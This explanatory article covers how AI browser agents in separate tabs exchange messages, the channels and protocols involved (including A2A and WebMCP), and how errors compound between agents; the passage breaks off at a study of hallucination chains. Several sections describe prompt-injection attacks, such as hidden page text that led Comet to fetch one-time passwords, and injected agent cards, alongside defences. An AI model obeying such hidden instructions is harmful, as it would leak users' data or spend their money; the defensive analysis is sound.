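# AI Agents in Separate Browser Tabs: How They Exchange Output, How the Exchange Fails, and How It Can Be Controlled

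## AI agents in browser tabs and the routes by which they reach each other

A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages, chooses the next step, and clicks, types or navigates for a person through software that controls the browser. Most browser agents work alone, but a user or developer can also run several in one browser, each in its own tab, and let them exchange messages, summaries and tasks without a person reading them. This saves the user from carrying information between tabs by hand, but it adds ways to fail. One agent can build on another's mistake, the group can drift from the user's request, a malicious instruction can reach agents that never opened the page it came from, and two agents can keep answering each other indefinitely. Researchers have run few experiments on this arrangement. Most of the evidence comes from single agents in browsers and from groups of agents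 outside the browser, and it only partly applies here.

Suppose a user has a conference in Lisbon from Wednesday 12 to Friday 14 May 2027, wants to arrive the evening before and be home by Saturday evening, and will spend at most 900 euros on the flight and the room. A flight agent works in a tab on an airline's site, a hotel agent in a tab on a booking site, and a calendar agent in a tab with the user's web calendar. The calendar agent reports a meeting that ends at 14:00 on the Tuesday. The flight agent finds a 310-euro round trip that lands at 21:40 that evening and returns on Saturday morning, and sends the details to the other two. The hotel agent then looks for four nights with late check-in for at most 590 euros. Once it has a room, the calendar agent enters everything in the calendar. Each message is a line or two of text, and the agent that receives it acts on it without having seen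 the page it came from.

### The agent loop, context and prompt injection

An *agent* is a language model in a loop. A program describes the surroundings to the model, the model chooses a tool and fills in the details, the program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model for the next round. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes one such round, drawing on a year of running a commercial agent sold by the company Vardanyan founded. On one web form, the raw HTML for a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" ran to more than 100 lines, nearly all of it layout. The agent instead gets the browser's accessibility tree, an outline that browsers maintain for screen readers, which describes the box in a couple of lines with a reference number (39), the role "textbox" and the label. To fill in the box, the model outputs a call to a typing tool with the number 39 and the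 text. Other agents work from screenshots, and many use both because the tree has gaps. Google Sheets and Figma, for instance, draw most of their interface on a canvas that has no separate elements to list.

A model's *context* is all the input it uses to produce its next output: the user's request, the developer's instructions, page snapshots, screenshots if the agent uses them, results of earlier tool calls and, in a group, messages from other agents. Long jobs fill the context quickly. The software can keep every snapshot or compress the history, and Vardanyan favours compression for long workflows. After compression, an agent that reports to another may be summarising its own summary, and the receiver cannot see the original page unless it opens the page itself.

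Inside an agent's context, the user's words and a web page's words are both just text. *Prompt injection* exploits this by placing text in content that an agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. Vardanyan describes an attack that the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The team hid instructions in white text on a white background and in HTML comments. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the hidden instructions and acted on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's guide to the add-on that lets its coding agent use Chrome, advises users to treat page content as untrusted. Google gives a similar warning about its own agent and requires the user's approval for sensitive actions, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Gemini Can Now Browse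 For You, But Should You Let It?* in October.

### Tabs and origins

A *tab* shows one page at a time and runs the scripts that page loads. Browsers tell sites apart by *origin*, the combination of a page's scheme, host name and port. Two pages have the same origin only if all three match. In *Understand origin and site boundaries*, Copes gives the example of https://notes.test and http://notes.test, which have the same host but different origins because their schemes differ. Adding a subdomain or changing the port also changes the origin.

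The *same-origin policy* is the browser rule that stops a script on one origin from reading data from another. The *Same-Origin Policy* chapter of the textbook for CS 161, a Berkeley computer security course, gives the example of a user who has Gmail and a malicious site open side by side. The malicious site's scripts must not be able to read the mail. According to *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards consortium W3C, one origin may generally send information to another but may not receive information from it. The three tabs in the Lisbon trip have different origins, so no script on the airline's page can read the calendar.

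### One agent, an orchestrator, or peers

Agents can plan the trip across those tabs in three ways. A single agent can work in all of them, moving from airline to hotel to calendar and keeping everything in one context. An *orchestrator*, an agent or program that assigns tasks and collects results, can give each tab its own worker and decide what information each worker gets about the others. Or three agents, one per tab, can work as *peers* that message each other directly, with none in charge.

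Products at the end of 2026 mostly use a single agent. OpenAI updated its ChatGPT extension for Chrome on October 15, 2026. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes its Chat mode, which reads the user's open tabs to answer a question, and its Work mode, which also operates the tabs to send messages, fill in forms, download files and sort tabs into groups. OpenAI's sample prompts are all jobs for one agent with several tabs. They include comparing three couches by dimensions, material, delivery time and return policy, copying vendors from the open tabs into a spreadsheet with source links, and filling in a new dentist's form and adding the appointment to two calendars. OpenAI announced the update for all ChatGPT plans, though Rijo found it unclear whether tab control works on every plan. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar,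 2026) notes that the extension can also fill in forms with information from the user's ChatGPT history and connected plugins.

Anthropic and Google both offer AI assistants that can work with several open browser tabs. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that lets Claude view and act at once in all the tabs a user drags into a designated group. Google's Gemini can draw on up to ten open tabs from Chrome's side panel, according to *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026). Its auto browse feature, which carries out tasks on web pages, was at first limited to Google's most expensive AI plans. Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India on December 4, 2026, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

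Of these products, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes closest to running several tab agents. Its Chrome extension puts each thread (a separate conversation with its own task) in its own tab group. *The Codex Chrome Extension* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post from May, describes running several threads in parallel. A user could start separate threads for a flight, a hotel and a calendar. The threads would not pass information to each other, so the user would have to do the orchestrator's job by hand, reading the flight times in one thread and pasting them into the next.

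A developer can already build an automatic orchestrator with a worker in each tab, since software such as Microsoft's Playwright MCP lets a model control a browser through tool calls. But neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's describes one agent handing a tab to another. Peer agents that message each other directly are found in experimental software such as peerd, so the peer tab agents available to study in late 2026 are mostly prototypes. The single-agent version could soon be readily available to hundreds of millions of people.

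The arrangement affects what can go wrong. A single agent has no messages to garble, but a hidden instruction on the hotel page enters the same context as the calendar. With an orchestrator, every message passes through one place where a program or a person can inspect it, but a mistake made there reaches all the workers. Peers have no such place, and *n* peers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might exchange messages, which is 3 for the Lisbon trip and 45 for a group of ten.

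### Routes from one tab to another

The language model usually runs on the vendor's servers. Anthropic explains that a side-panel session belongs to the user's Claude account and can continue on another device. A "tab agent" is therefore an agent that works only or mainly in a tab, wherever the computing happens. A vendor could connect two of its own agents on its servers without using the browser. When the exchange runs through the browser, developers have half a dozen possible routes. The safety of a route depends mostly on who can write to it and whether the receiver can establish who wrote.

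BroadcastChannel is the simplest route. As Google's *BroadcastChannel API* explains, a script opens a channel by name, and its messages reach every other listener on that channel in any tab, frame or background worker of the same origin. No server is involved. Willison's *Multi-Tab Sync Chat* (2025) offers a small page on which a chat message from one tab appears in all the others. Nadel's *Cross-Document Communication With The Broadcast Channel API In JavaScript* compares BroadcastChannel with the older postMessage and notes that the sender doesn't need to know which tabs are listening and that the messages stay on one device. BroadcastChannel can't connect the agents in the Lisbon trip as it stands, because the three sites have different origins. It would work if one company served a control page for each agent from a single origin.

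Any script on that origin can write to the channel, including advertising or analytics code that the page has loaded from elsewhere, since such code runs with the page's own origin. The receiver gets the origin of each message but can't use it to tell senders apart, because it is the same for all of them. Nadel's demonstration adds a "type" field to each message so that the receiving code can sort them, and Nadel points out that this is only a convention. A "from: flight agent" field would also be only a convention, since any script on the origin could write it.

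The function window.postMessage can send messages between pages from different origins. According to MDN's *Window*, a page in the developer reference that Mozilla hosts, the sending script must already hold a reference to the target window, for example because it opened that window or because one page sits in a frame inside the other. Tabs that the user opened separately have no such reference. A trip-planning page that had opened the airline, hotel and calendar tabs might be able to send messages to each of them, but the sites' own scripts would still have to listen for those messages, and an airline has little reason to support messages from a hotel agent.

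In cross-document messaging, the browser attaches the sender's origin to every message, and the receiving code can compare it with the origins it expects. If the code skips that check, it accepts messages from any window that has a reference to the receiver's window. The sender can restrict delivery by naming the origin that the target must have; by default the message goes only to a window of the sender's own origin. The origin identifies only the site, which may be compromised. WHATWG's *Cross-document messaging*, a chapter of the HTML standard, therefore advises developers to check a message's format even after checking its origin, because an attacker who has taken over a trusted sender could otherwise use it to attack the receiver. That advice predates language-model agents and fits them badly, because it is harder for a program to verify that a polite sentence about late check-in contains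 no instruction than to verify that a price is a number.

The same chapter describes a stricter variant, in which two scripts share a private two-way pipe. Each end of the pipe is a *port*, and a script can hand its port to another script. In WHATWG's example, a game needs to add one person to the user's address book. The address book creates a pipe that accepts only one "add contact" request and passes the far end to the social site that hosts the game, which forwards it to the game. A calendar could similarly give the hotel agent a port that accepts exactly one booking. Any script that holds the port can write to it. The calendar could determine which permission a message came under, but not necessarily how many times the port had been handed on.

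Browser extensions get around the origin problem differently, and are probably the most practical route for tab agents. An extension can place small programs, called *content scripts*, in the pages the user visits, and it has a background process, the *service worker*, that belongs to no page. A content script in the hotel tab reads the price and sends it to the service worker, which sends it on to a content script in the calendar tab. Google's *Message passing* gives the maximum message size as 64 MiB, enough for several million words. Other extensions can also send messages to the service worker if its developer has set it up to listen for them, and so can web pages on sites the developer has listed.

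The service worker receives a record of the sender with each message, such as an extension's identifier or a page's address. It can therefore distinguish the hotel tab from the airline tab, which BroadcastChannel doesn't allow. Google nonetheless tells developers to assume that an attacker may have crafted any message from a content script, because a malicious page might take over the process running that script. In some set-ups the record is missing. In *Externally connectable and sanitize senders*, a thread on the Chromium extensions forum, Skenderovic (2026) asked about a content script that runs in the page's "main world", where the page's own scripts run. Oliver Dunk replied that Chrome can't fill in the extension's identifier there because it can't distinguish that script's messages from those of any other script on the page.

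All of these routes stay within one browser, but WebRTC connects two browsers directly, even on different machines. It is the technology behind many video calls in web pages, and it can carry text as well as video. If a colleague is coming to Lisbon too, the user's calendar agent could use it to reach the colleague's calendar agent. The two browsers first have to exchange connection details through another channel, usually a server. After that, only the two ends can write, and encryption keeps others from altering the messages. Whether the user's agent has reached the colleague's agent depends on that first exchange. If the server that handled it was dishonest or careless, the encrypted connection may be to a stranger.

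Agents can also communicate by leaving data where another agent will find it. Web Storage and IndexedDB, the two main places where pages keep data in the browser, are separated by origin, as Copes explains, so any script can read what another script on the same origin has stored. Neither records who wrote the data unless the writer includes that information. A stored note may also outlast the exchange it was written for. The hotel agent might save "budget 590 euros" in May, and another agent on the same site might read it in September. Product features can also pass on information without anyone intending it. When a user has turned on Codex's memory setting, Codex can use saved memories while it works in Chrome, so something it saved during one task could appear in the context of another.

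The last route needs no programming. One agent writes in an ordinary page, such as a shared document, a spreadsheet or an email draft, and another agent reads it. OpenAI's spreadsheet prompt already has an agent do the first half of this. Anyone with permission to edit the document can also write to it, and anyone can write on a page with public comments or reviews. Many document editors keep a revision history, but it records accounts, and these agents work in the user's own. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* explains that the company's coding agent shares the browser's login state. If the flight agent and the hotel agent both edit the itinerary, the history will show the user making every change. An agent that checked the history to decide whether to trust a line would find the user's name, which it has more reason to obey than any other. Separate tab groups, like those in Codex,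 don't prevent this, because they share one Chrome profile and its accounts.

### Why the same-origin policy does not restrain an agent

Suppose one agent, or two agents with a channel between them, copy the hotel's address into the calendar. The extension can read the hotel tab because the user accepted the extension's permissions when installing it. For Codex, these include reading and changing all data on all websites. Once the address is in the model's context, the model outputs a tool call to type it into a field on the calendar page, and the extension carries out the call. According to Anthropic, Claude clicks and types using the "debugger" permission. The calendar's own script then saves the entry to the calendar's server.

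At no point did the hotel page's scripts read the calendar's data, or the calendar's scripts read the hotel's. The data moved through the model's context, which has no origin, much as it would if a person read one tab and typed into the other. Browsers have always allowed that, on the reasonable assumption that people know what they are copying and why. The assumption fails when an agent is under prompt injection, because a hidden line on the hotel page, which can't read the calendar itself, can cause an agent with access to read it. Vardanyan cites security vendors' analyses that describe this as a bypass of the same-origin policy, and researchers have since measured such leaks between origins. A cleaner interface between page and agent, such as the proposed WebMCP, would replace some of the clicking and typing but leave this path through the context open.

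Vendors have added their own controls where the policy no longer applies. By default, Codex asks before it uses a new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline. This is a sensible check on which sites the agent visits but a weak one on the data it carries between them, since a user who has separately approved the hotel site and the calendar has never been asked whether text may pass from one to the other. Keeping data out of the context is a firmer protection, and Anthropic does this in two ways. When Claude needs to sign in to a site, the password manager 1Password can enter the password directly into the page, so Claude never sees it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a separate browser for Claude that leaves out the user's own tabs and logins. A calendar agent in that browser could not read the user's calendar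 until the user signed in there.

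## Protocols for finding peers, handing over tasks and returning results

A channel between two tabs delivers text but doesn't specify what the receiver should do with it. If the flight agent posts "landing 21:40 Tuesday, 590 euros left" to the other two, the hotel agent may book a room, or it may treat the message as background and wait for a request. A *coordination protocol* is a set of rules that removes this ambiguity. For the Lisbon trip, the rules must specify which agents are running and how to reach them, what each one can do, how one agent offers a task and another accepts or declines it, how agents report results and failures, and who may change shared resources such as the calendar and the budget.

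Agents that share a budget can overspend even when every message arrives. Suppose the 310-euro flight sells out before it is booked, and the flight agent buys another for 350. That leaves 550 euros for the room, but the hotel agent is still working from the earlier message and books one for 585. Each agent stayed within the figure it had, but the trip costs 935 euros, 35 over the limit. One remedy is to put a single agent or program in charge of the budget and have the others ask it before they spend.

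These problems are much older than language models. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), Reid Smith modelled the division of work between computers on commercial tendering. A *manager* announces a task, the machines able to do it send bids, and the manager awards it to one of them. The winner does the work and reports back, or splits the task and acts as manager for the pieces. With three hotel agents in tabs on different booking sites, the calendar agent could announce "four nights, at most 590 euros", collect three prices and award the booking to the cheapest. The replies would also answer two of the earlier questions, because only agents that are running and able to do the job will bid. But the bids are still the bidders' own claims, and a hotel agent that forgot the city tax would have an unfair advantage. A 2025 draft at the internet standards body IETF, which proposes web-style addresses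 for agents, still lists contract net alongside the protocols of the past two years.

### One resident agent per tab

peerd, the experimental extension mentioned earlier, runs agents inside the user's existing browser, with the user's own key for a model provider and no server of its own. As its developer NotASithLord explained in *Show HN*, a June 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, any chat session could at that time change any tab, which was "not great". One session could be halfway through a payment form when another sent the same tab to a map.

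The design then in progress gives each tab a single *resident* agent. Only the resident has tools for changing its tab, and agents otherwise communicate by message. Suppose a user asks peerd to rerun a calculation in a code notebook. The orchestrator session has no tools for working in tabs, so it sends the request to the notebook's resident, which reruns the calculation and sends a message back. A second session that needs the same notebook has to send its request to the same resident, which can take the requests in turn. This resident has instructions and tools only for notebooks; a tab running a Linux virtual machine would have a resident with different ones. NotASithLord also expects shorter prompts, since no agent needs instructions for tabs it can't work in.

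peerd already had separate agents for reading ordinary web pages. The main session never receives the page itself. It passes a question to a *web runner*, which has no access to secrets or to tools beyond that page, and the runner returns a summary. For a hotel page, the main session might get one line with a price and a cancellation date. peerd puts markers around the page text that the runner reads, and again around the summary that the main session reads, with instructions to treat whatever is inside as information and not as orders. A commenter asked what would stop a summary from carrying a malicious instruction upward anyway. NotASithLord replied that the markers were one defence among several and "definitely not a silver bullet".

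This combines the arrangements in the previous section. An orchestrator hands out the work, but it can't bypass a resident and operate its tab directly. peerd also has a rudimentary network that links different users' browsers over WebRTC. In June it let people add contacts and share apps, and the developer hoped to let agents use it too.

It is unclear whether the resident design ever shipped. Peerd's *Docs*, written before the extension's launch, leave subagents and connections between users for later versions and don't mention residents. Good First Issue's *NotASithLord repositories*, a page in an index of open-source projects, dates the last code change to 16 August 2026. The design offers a simple answer to the ownership question, but that answer has a gap. If a user has the same calendar open in two tabs, each tab's resident could follow the rule and still overwrite the other's entries.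 A booking site may likewise keep one basket per account, however many tabs are open. For the Lisbon trip, a single calendar agent would have to own the calendar account rather than the tab it works in. The rule also needs a way to release a tab whose resident has crashed, or no other agent could use it.

### Registering and calling agents in Harbor

Harbor lets web pages request access to AI through the browser, much as they request access to the camera, and the user decides which pages get it. In January, Krikorian (2026) set out the idea for Mozilla in *Your AI, Your Context*, describing it as "a proposal, not a finished standard". The working version consists of two browser extensions. One gives pages the new functions and manages permissions, and the other connects pages to a model and to tools.

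The draft *Web Agent API*, now at version 1.4, includes four calls for groups of agents: register, discover, invoke and delegate. The names suggest that the hotel agent would first register so that others can find it. The flight agent would then find it with a discovery call, and either invoke it for a single request or delegate a piece of work to it. An agent given delegated work can have no more authority than the agent that delegated it. A single *policy engine* checks every call against the user's permissions and logs the decision.

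Harbor's architecture document lists the errors a caller can receive. One code means the agent doesn't exist, and another means it exists but isn't accepting requests. A flight agent that receives the first should look for a different hotel agent, but one that receives the second may only need to try again later. Other codes indicate a timeout or an exhausted budget. By default, a run may make five tool calls, an origin may have two calls running at once, and a call times out after 30 seconds. Five calls is tight for booking a hotel, because one search, two room pages and a cancellation policy would leave only one call for the booking form.

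By default, agents cannot call each other, click or type on pages, or run a task by themselves. The user has to switch on each of these abilities. In the multi-agent example among the *Web Agent API Demos*, an orchestrator coordinates three other agents: a searcher that queries Google, a reader that extracts the content of the pages, and a writer that turns the findings into an article. This is closer to a sequence of steps than to a conversation between peers, but it does exercise the handoffs.

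Harbor ties permissions to origins, while peerd's planned design ties control to tabs. Two tabs on the same calendar site therefore have the same permissions in Harbor, and a permission for the hotel site doesn't apply to the airline's. This limits what each site can do but doesn't determine which of two permitted agents goes first. Harbor receives a page's requests through postMessage, so it can attribute a request to a tab and an origin, but not to a specific agent when the page has several.

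### Tools offered by servers and by pages

In both designs, agents can address other agents. The most widely used protocol in this area, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, only connects an agent to tools. A program called an *MCP server* supplies a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of the inputs it takes. The agent's software puts the list in the model's context, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Playwright MCP, the software from the previous section that lets a model control a browser, is an MCP server. When an agent uses several servers, two of their tools may have the same name, so Harbor puts the server's name in front, as in "github/search_issues".

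*WebMCP*, a Web Machine Learning Community Group draft whose editors work at Microsoft and Google, describes web pages that use it as MCP servers that run in the page's own script instead of on the company's machines. A developer can register a JavaScript function as a tool or add annotations to an ordinary HTML form. A hotel site could then offer a tool called "search_rooms" that takes two dates and a maximum price. The hotel agent would call it directly, without having to work out from the accessibility tree which text box holds the check-in date. Chrome for Developers (2026) lists travel booking among the intended uses. A tool can also ask the user to confirm a sensitive step such as a purchase.

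An agent can't find out which sites have WebMCP tools without visiting them. For the trip, the agent has to open each booking site in a tab to learn whether "search_rooms" exists there. A page embedded in another page from a different origin can't register tools unless the outer page allows it.

WebMCP gives two agents no direct way to communicate. A page could offer one tool for leaving notes and another for reading them, and agents in two tabs could use these as a mailbox. The page's developer would then have to define who may write notes, what a note commits its reader to do, and what happens when no one replies.

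WebMCP is also the least settled of these protocols. It is a draft report from a W3C community group, and is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one. Chrome has offered it since version 149 as an *origin trial*, in which sites sign up to test an unfinished feature. According to specification.website's *WebMCP*, pages now reach it through document.modelContext, but Harbor's documents still use the older name, navigator.modelContext.

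MCP has a more stable host in the Agentic AI Foundation, which started within the Linux Foundation in December 2025 and is backed by companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Since August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation has also hosted A2A, the main protocol for exchanges between agents (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

### Agent2Agent: cards, tasks and messages

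In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, the agent that asks for work is the *client* and the agent that does it is the *server*. The same agent can be a client in one exchange and a server in the next. Calling a tool runs a function, whereas an A2A server may spend an hour on a task, ask a question or refuse. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, emphasises that the server is opaque by design, so the client doesn't see its tools, memory, model or plan.

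A client learns about a server from its *agent card*, a file that the server normally publishes at a fixed path on its domain, /.well-known/agent-card.json. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a card must include a name, a description, a version, the agent's input and output formats, its optional capabilities, its *skills*, and a list of addresses in order of preference. It can also specify how callers must authenticate and include a signature. Each skill has a name, a description and some keywords, and may include sample requests. A2A doesn't define what "hotel booking" covers, so the client's model has to read the description and judge whether it fits, as Ghumare points out in the guide's second part. There is also no standard registry, so a client that doesn't have a server's domain has to find the server through a catalogue that someone maintains.

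This suits companies' servers better than tabs. In production, any address on the card must use HTTPS, and a tab agent has no such address of its own where others could call it. The vendor could run a server that answers for the tab, or an extension could carry A2A messages over its own internal messaging, since the protocol lets developers add to its three standard ways of transporting messages. The closest thing in use to one tab agent handing a task to another may be on phones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside individual apps. Celia can hand a long-running task to an app's agent.

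A server can answer a simple request with a single message. Otherwise it creates a *task*, which is always in one of nine states. In the examples below, the flight agent has asked the hotel agent for a room.

| State | Type | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SUBMITTED | active | The hotel agent has received the task |
| WORKING | active | It is searching |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | interrupted | It needs to know whether a shared bathroom is acceptable |
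| AUTH_REQUIRED | interrupted | It has found a room and needs approval to pay |
| COMPLETED | terminal | It has booked the room |
| FAILED | terminal | The payment page kept returning errors |
| CANCELED | terminal | The flight agent withdrew the request |
| REJECTED | terminal | It declined, because its site has no hotels in Lisbon |
| UNSPECIFIED | placeholder | None: the data format needs a value for zero |

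Distinguishing failure from rejection helps a client decide whether to try again. A failed booking may be worth another attempt, but there is no point in repeating a request for Lisbon hotels that a site rejected because it has none. A task in a terminal state stays there, and a client that sends it another message gets an error.

A *message* has an identifier, a role and one or more *parts*, each of which holds text, a file, a link or structured data. It can also identify the task it belongs to, the *context* that groups related tasks (an identifier here, not a model's input), and other tasks it refers to. It can carry free-form metadata and a list of extensions as well. The role name ROLE_USER is misleading because it marks any message from the client to the server, and the client may be another agent. If software copied this label unchanged into the hotel agent's model input, the hotel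 agent could treat a request from the flight agent as an instruction from the person.

Agents return the results of a task as *artifacts*, separately from messages. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises agents not to put results in messages, and it forbids clients and servers to rely on messages to deliver critical information. If the flight agent's connection drops while the hotel agent is sending a progress message that the room is non-refundable, the flight agent may never receive the warning. A warning in the artifact would still be there when the flight agent reconnected.

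### A2A's governance and its rivals

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0, the first stable release, came out in March 2026 and is still the latest that the specification lists. It broke software written for earlier versions, so guides from 2025 are mostly wrong in their details. On August 17, 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is backed by more than 150 organisations.

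Some of the competition has disappeared. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Cisco created AGNTCY, a project for agent discovery and communication, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation as well, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Another IETF draft would cover much of the same ground, with a common web interface for calling agents and a registry for looking them up, which A2A lacks. W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* is working on protocols for agents to discover, identify and work with each other across the web. A draft report from a second group, the W3C Web Agents Community Group, relates these efforts to older research on groups of agents and describes the overlaps between the new protocols as unclear.

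The choice of protocol matters less for three agents in one person's browser than for agents run by different companies, because one developer may well write all three, and any consistent set of states and messages would work. A2A's advantage is that its developers have already worked through the awkward cases, several of which arise in a booking.

### The Lisbon trip as an A2A exchange

Suppose the browser extension can carry A2A messages between the tabs. The flight agent reads the hotel agent's card, finds a skill for booking rooms, and sends this message:

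```json
{
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "messageId": "msg-1",
  "parts": [
    {"text": "Book a room near the venue. The guest lands at 21:40."},
    {"data": {"checkIn": "2027-05-11", "checkOut": "2027-05-15",
              "maxTotal": 590, "currency": "EUR"}}
  ]
}
```

A2A defines the outer fields, but developers choose the names inside "data", and both agents need to interpret them the same way. If one agent includes taxes in "maxTotal" and the other excludes them, the message is still valid, but the receiving agent works with the wrong budget.

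The hotel agent creates a task, gives it an identifier, and returns it. The task goes from SUBMITTED to WORKING. The agent finds a room for 574 euros in a small hotel whose reception closes at 23:00, so it moves the task to INPUT_REQUIRED and asks whether the guest will arrive before then. The flight agent answers with the same task identifier. It has the landing time from the airline's page, which doesn't cover the queue for luggage or the ride into town. The model will probably answer anyway, and the hotel agent can't tell whether "yes, before 23:00" is a guess or the result of a check.

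Next the hotel agent needs permission to pay and moves the task to AUTH_REQUIRED. The flight agent can't grant this, so it asks the user. If it were working for another agent, it could move its own task to AUTH_REQUIRED and pass the request to that agent. Ghumare warns against sending the credential back through the same chain of agents, because each of them could read it. It should reach the hotel agent by a separate route, for example when the user signs in directly in the hotel tab. Once the room is booked, the task becomes COMPLETED, with an artifact that holds the hotel's name, the dates, the price and the confirmation number.

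The hotel agent now becomes a client. It sends the booking to the calendar agent, which opens a new task with its own identifier, and the flight agent does the same with the flight. The calendar agent has no guaranteed way to tell that both belong to one trip. A server may accept a context identifier that a client proposes, or it may reject the message with an error, so the developers would have to add a trip number to each message themselves, for instance in the metadata.

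An ordinary timeout could cause the most expensive mistake. Unless the client requests an immediate reply, its first call waits until the task finishes or pauses, and Ghumare suspects this default whenever developers complain of timeouts. If the flight agent's call times out while the hotel agent is still working, the flight agent may send the request again. Servers can use the message identifier to recognise a repeat but don't have to, and a server that doesn't check could book two rooms. It is safer to request an immediate reply, keep the task identifier, and look up the task before resending the request. A client that has lost the identifier can request a list of its tasks.

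A2A also has no bidding round like the one in contract net, because it has no core operation for announcing a task to many agents or awarding it to one. The flight agent could imitate a bidding round by asking three hotel agents for prices and then sending a booking request to the cheapest. The room may be gone by then, because a price in an artifact isn't a reservation unless the agents have agreed to treat it as one.

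### What the format leaves unchecked

The protocol does make the exchange orderly. Every task has a unique identifier and a known state, and updates on a live connection arrive in the order the server produced them. If the server instead sends updates to a web address the client has registered, it must attempt each delivery at least once, and the client has to be ready for duplicates. Servers must also reject invalid inputs and callers without proper credentials. A developer who designed messages for three tab agents from scratch would probably get some of this wrong.

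None of this ensures that the content is true. If the 574-euro price leaves out a city tax, the artifact is still well formed. Messages have no dedicated field for evidence, but developers can add one through the metadata or an extension, and the specification's sample agent card includes an extension for citations. With a link to the hotel's page, the flight agent could check the price, but it would have to open the page itself, and avoiding that was much of the reason for using a hotel agent.

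Signatures on agent cards can also give a false sense of assurance. The Agentic AI Foundation advertises them as a means of verifying identity, but according to Ghumare's account on the foundation's own site, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. It does not show whether that key belongs to an organisation worth trusting with a booking, since a dishonest hotel agent can sign its card too. The card's descriptions also go into the client's context, so a malicious card can carry injected instructions.

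The hotel agent also cannot tell whether a request serves the user. It can check that the flight agent has valid credentials and permission to request bookings. But if the flight agent misreads the conference dates and asks for five nights, or a hidden line on the airline's page causes it to ask for the most expensive suite, the request has the same credentials and form as a proper one. AUTH_REQUIRED lets a person step in, but only if the server uses it. Even then, the person may see only the flight agent's paraphrase of what the hotel agent asked.

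The protocol only partly covers how an exchange stops. A finished task can't be reopened, but the client can immediately start a new one in the same context, and the server decides whether a context ever expires. Suppose the hotel agent asks the flight agent for an earlier arrival, the flight agent asks the hotel agent for a later check-in, and each completes the other's task with a counterproposal. Every task would end in COMPLETED while the exchange continued. Messages have no standard field for counting handoffs, so a hop limit would have to go in the metadata, an extension, or the software that runs the agents. Harbor's limit of five tool calls per run is an example of the last option. It would cut this exchange short, but it would also cut short a slow but useful hotel search.

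## How factual errors grow or shrink as agents reuse each other's output

A correctly formatted message can still contain a wrong arrival time. Suppose the user in the Lisbon example lives in a city one hour ahead of Lisbon. The airline's page lists the landing time as 21:40, which is already Lisbon time, but the flight agent subtracts an hour anyway and reports 20:40. The hotel agent then books a guesthouse whose reception closes at 22:00, and the calendar agent adds a dinner at 21:45. Neither agent has read the airline's page, and each message that repeats 20:40 makes it look better confirmed.

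*Error amplification* is a rise in the number or effect of errors as output passes between agents, and *attenuation* is a fall. Experiments have found both, but none used agents in browser tabs, so how well their results apply to a group of tab agents depends on which experimental conditions the group would share.

### Two formulas for a chain of agents

Take first a chain in which nobody corrects anything. Each time an agent restates the arrival time, it has a chance *p* of getting it wrong. The chance that the time survives *n* restatements is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is:

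1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Three agents that each mention the time in three or four messages would produce about ten such messages.

Real agents sometimes notice mistakes. Let *c* be the chance that an agent that receives a wrong time restores the right one, and let *e*(*t*) be the chance that the time is wrong after *t* restatements. Then:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*)(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*(*t*))*p*

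The first term covers a wrong time that no agent corrects, and the second covers a right time that an agent makes wrong. If *c* is zero and the time starts out right, this formula gives the same answer as the first one. Otherwise *e*(*t*) moves towards the level at which corrections balance new mistakes, where *e* × *c* = (1 − *e*) × *p*, so *e* = *p*/(*p* + *c*).

If each restatement has a 5% chance (*p*) of making a correct arrival time wrong and a 20% chance (*c*) of correcting a wrong one, the chance that the time is wrong settles at 0.05/0.25, or 20%. If the correction rate is only 2%, it settles at 0.05/0.07, or about 71%. The approach is gradual, because each restatement multiplies the distance from the final level by 1 − *p* − *c*. After ten restatements, the chance of a wrong time is 19% in the first case and 37% in the second. A 2% correction rate is hardly better than none in a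 short exchange, and in a long one the chance of a wrong time still rises, reaching 63% after thirty restatements.

The formulas treat the time as simply right or wrong and keep *p* and *c* constant. Their weakest assumption is independence, which means that one agent's error has no bearing on whether the next agent makes an error or notices the first one. If all three agents run on the same model, the hotel agent might check the airline's page, subtract the same hour and wrongly confirm 20:40. In the extreme case, ten agents that share every mistake are either all right or all wrong, so the chance of an error stays at 5% instead of rising to 40%. But *c* is then also zero, so no agent in the chain can correct an error when it occurs.

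### A chain that reduced errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. The study ran 500 chains of agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

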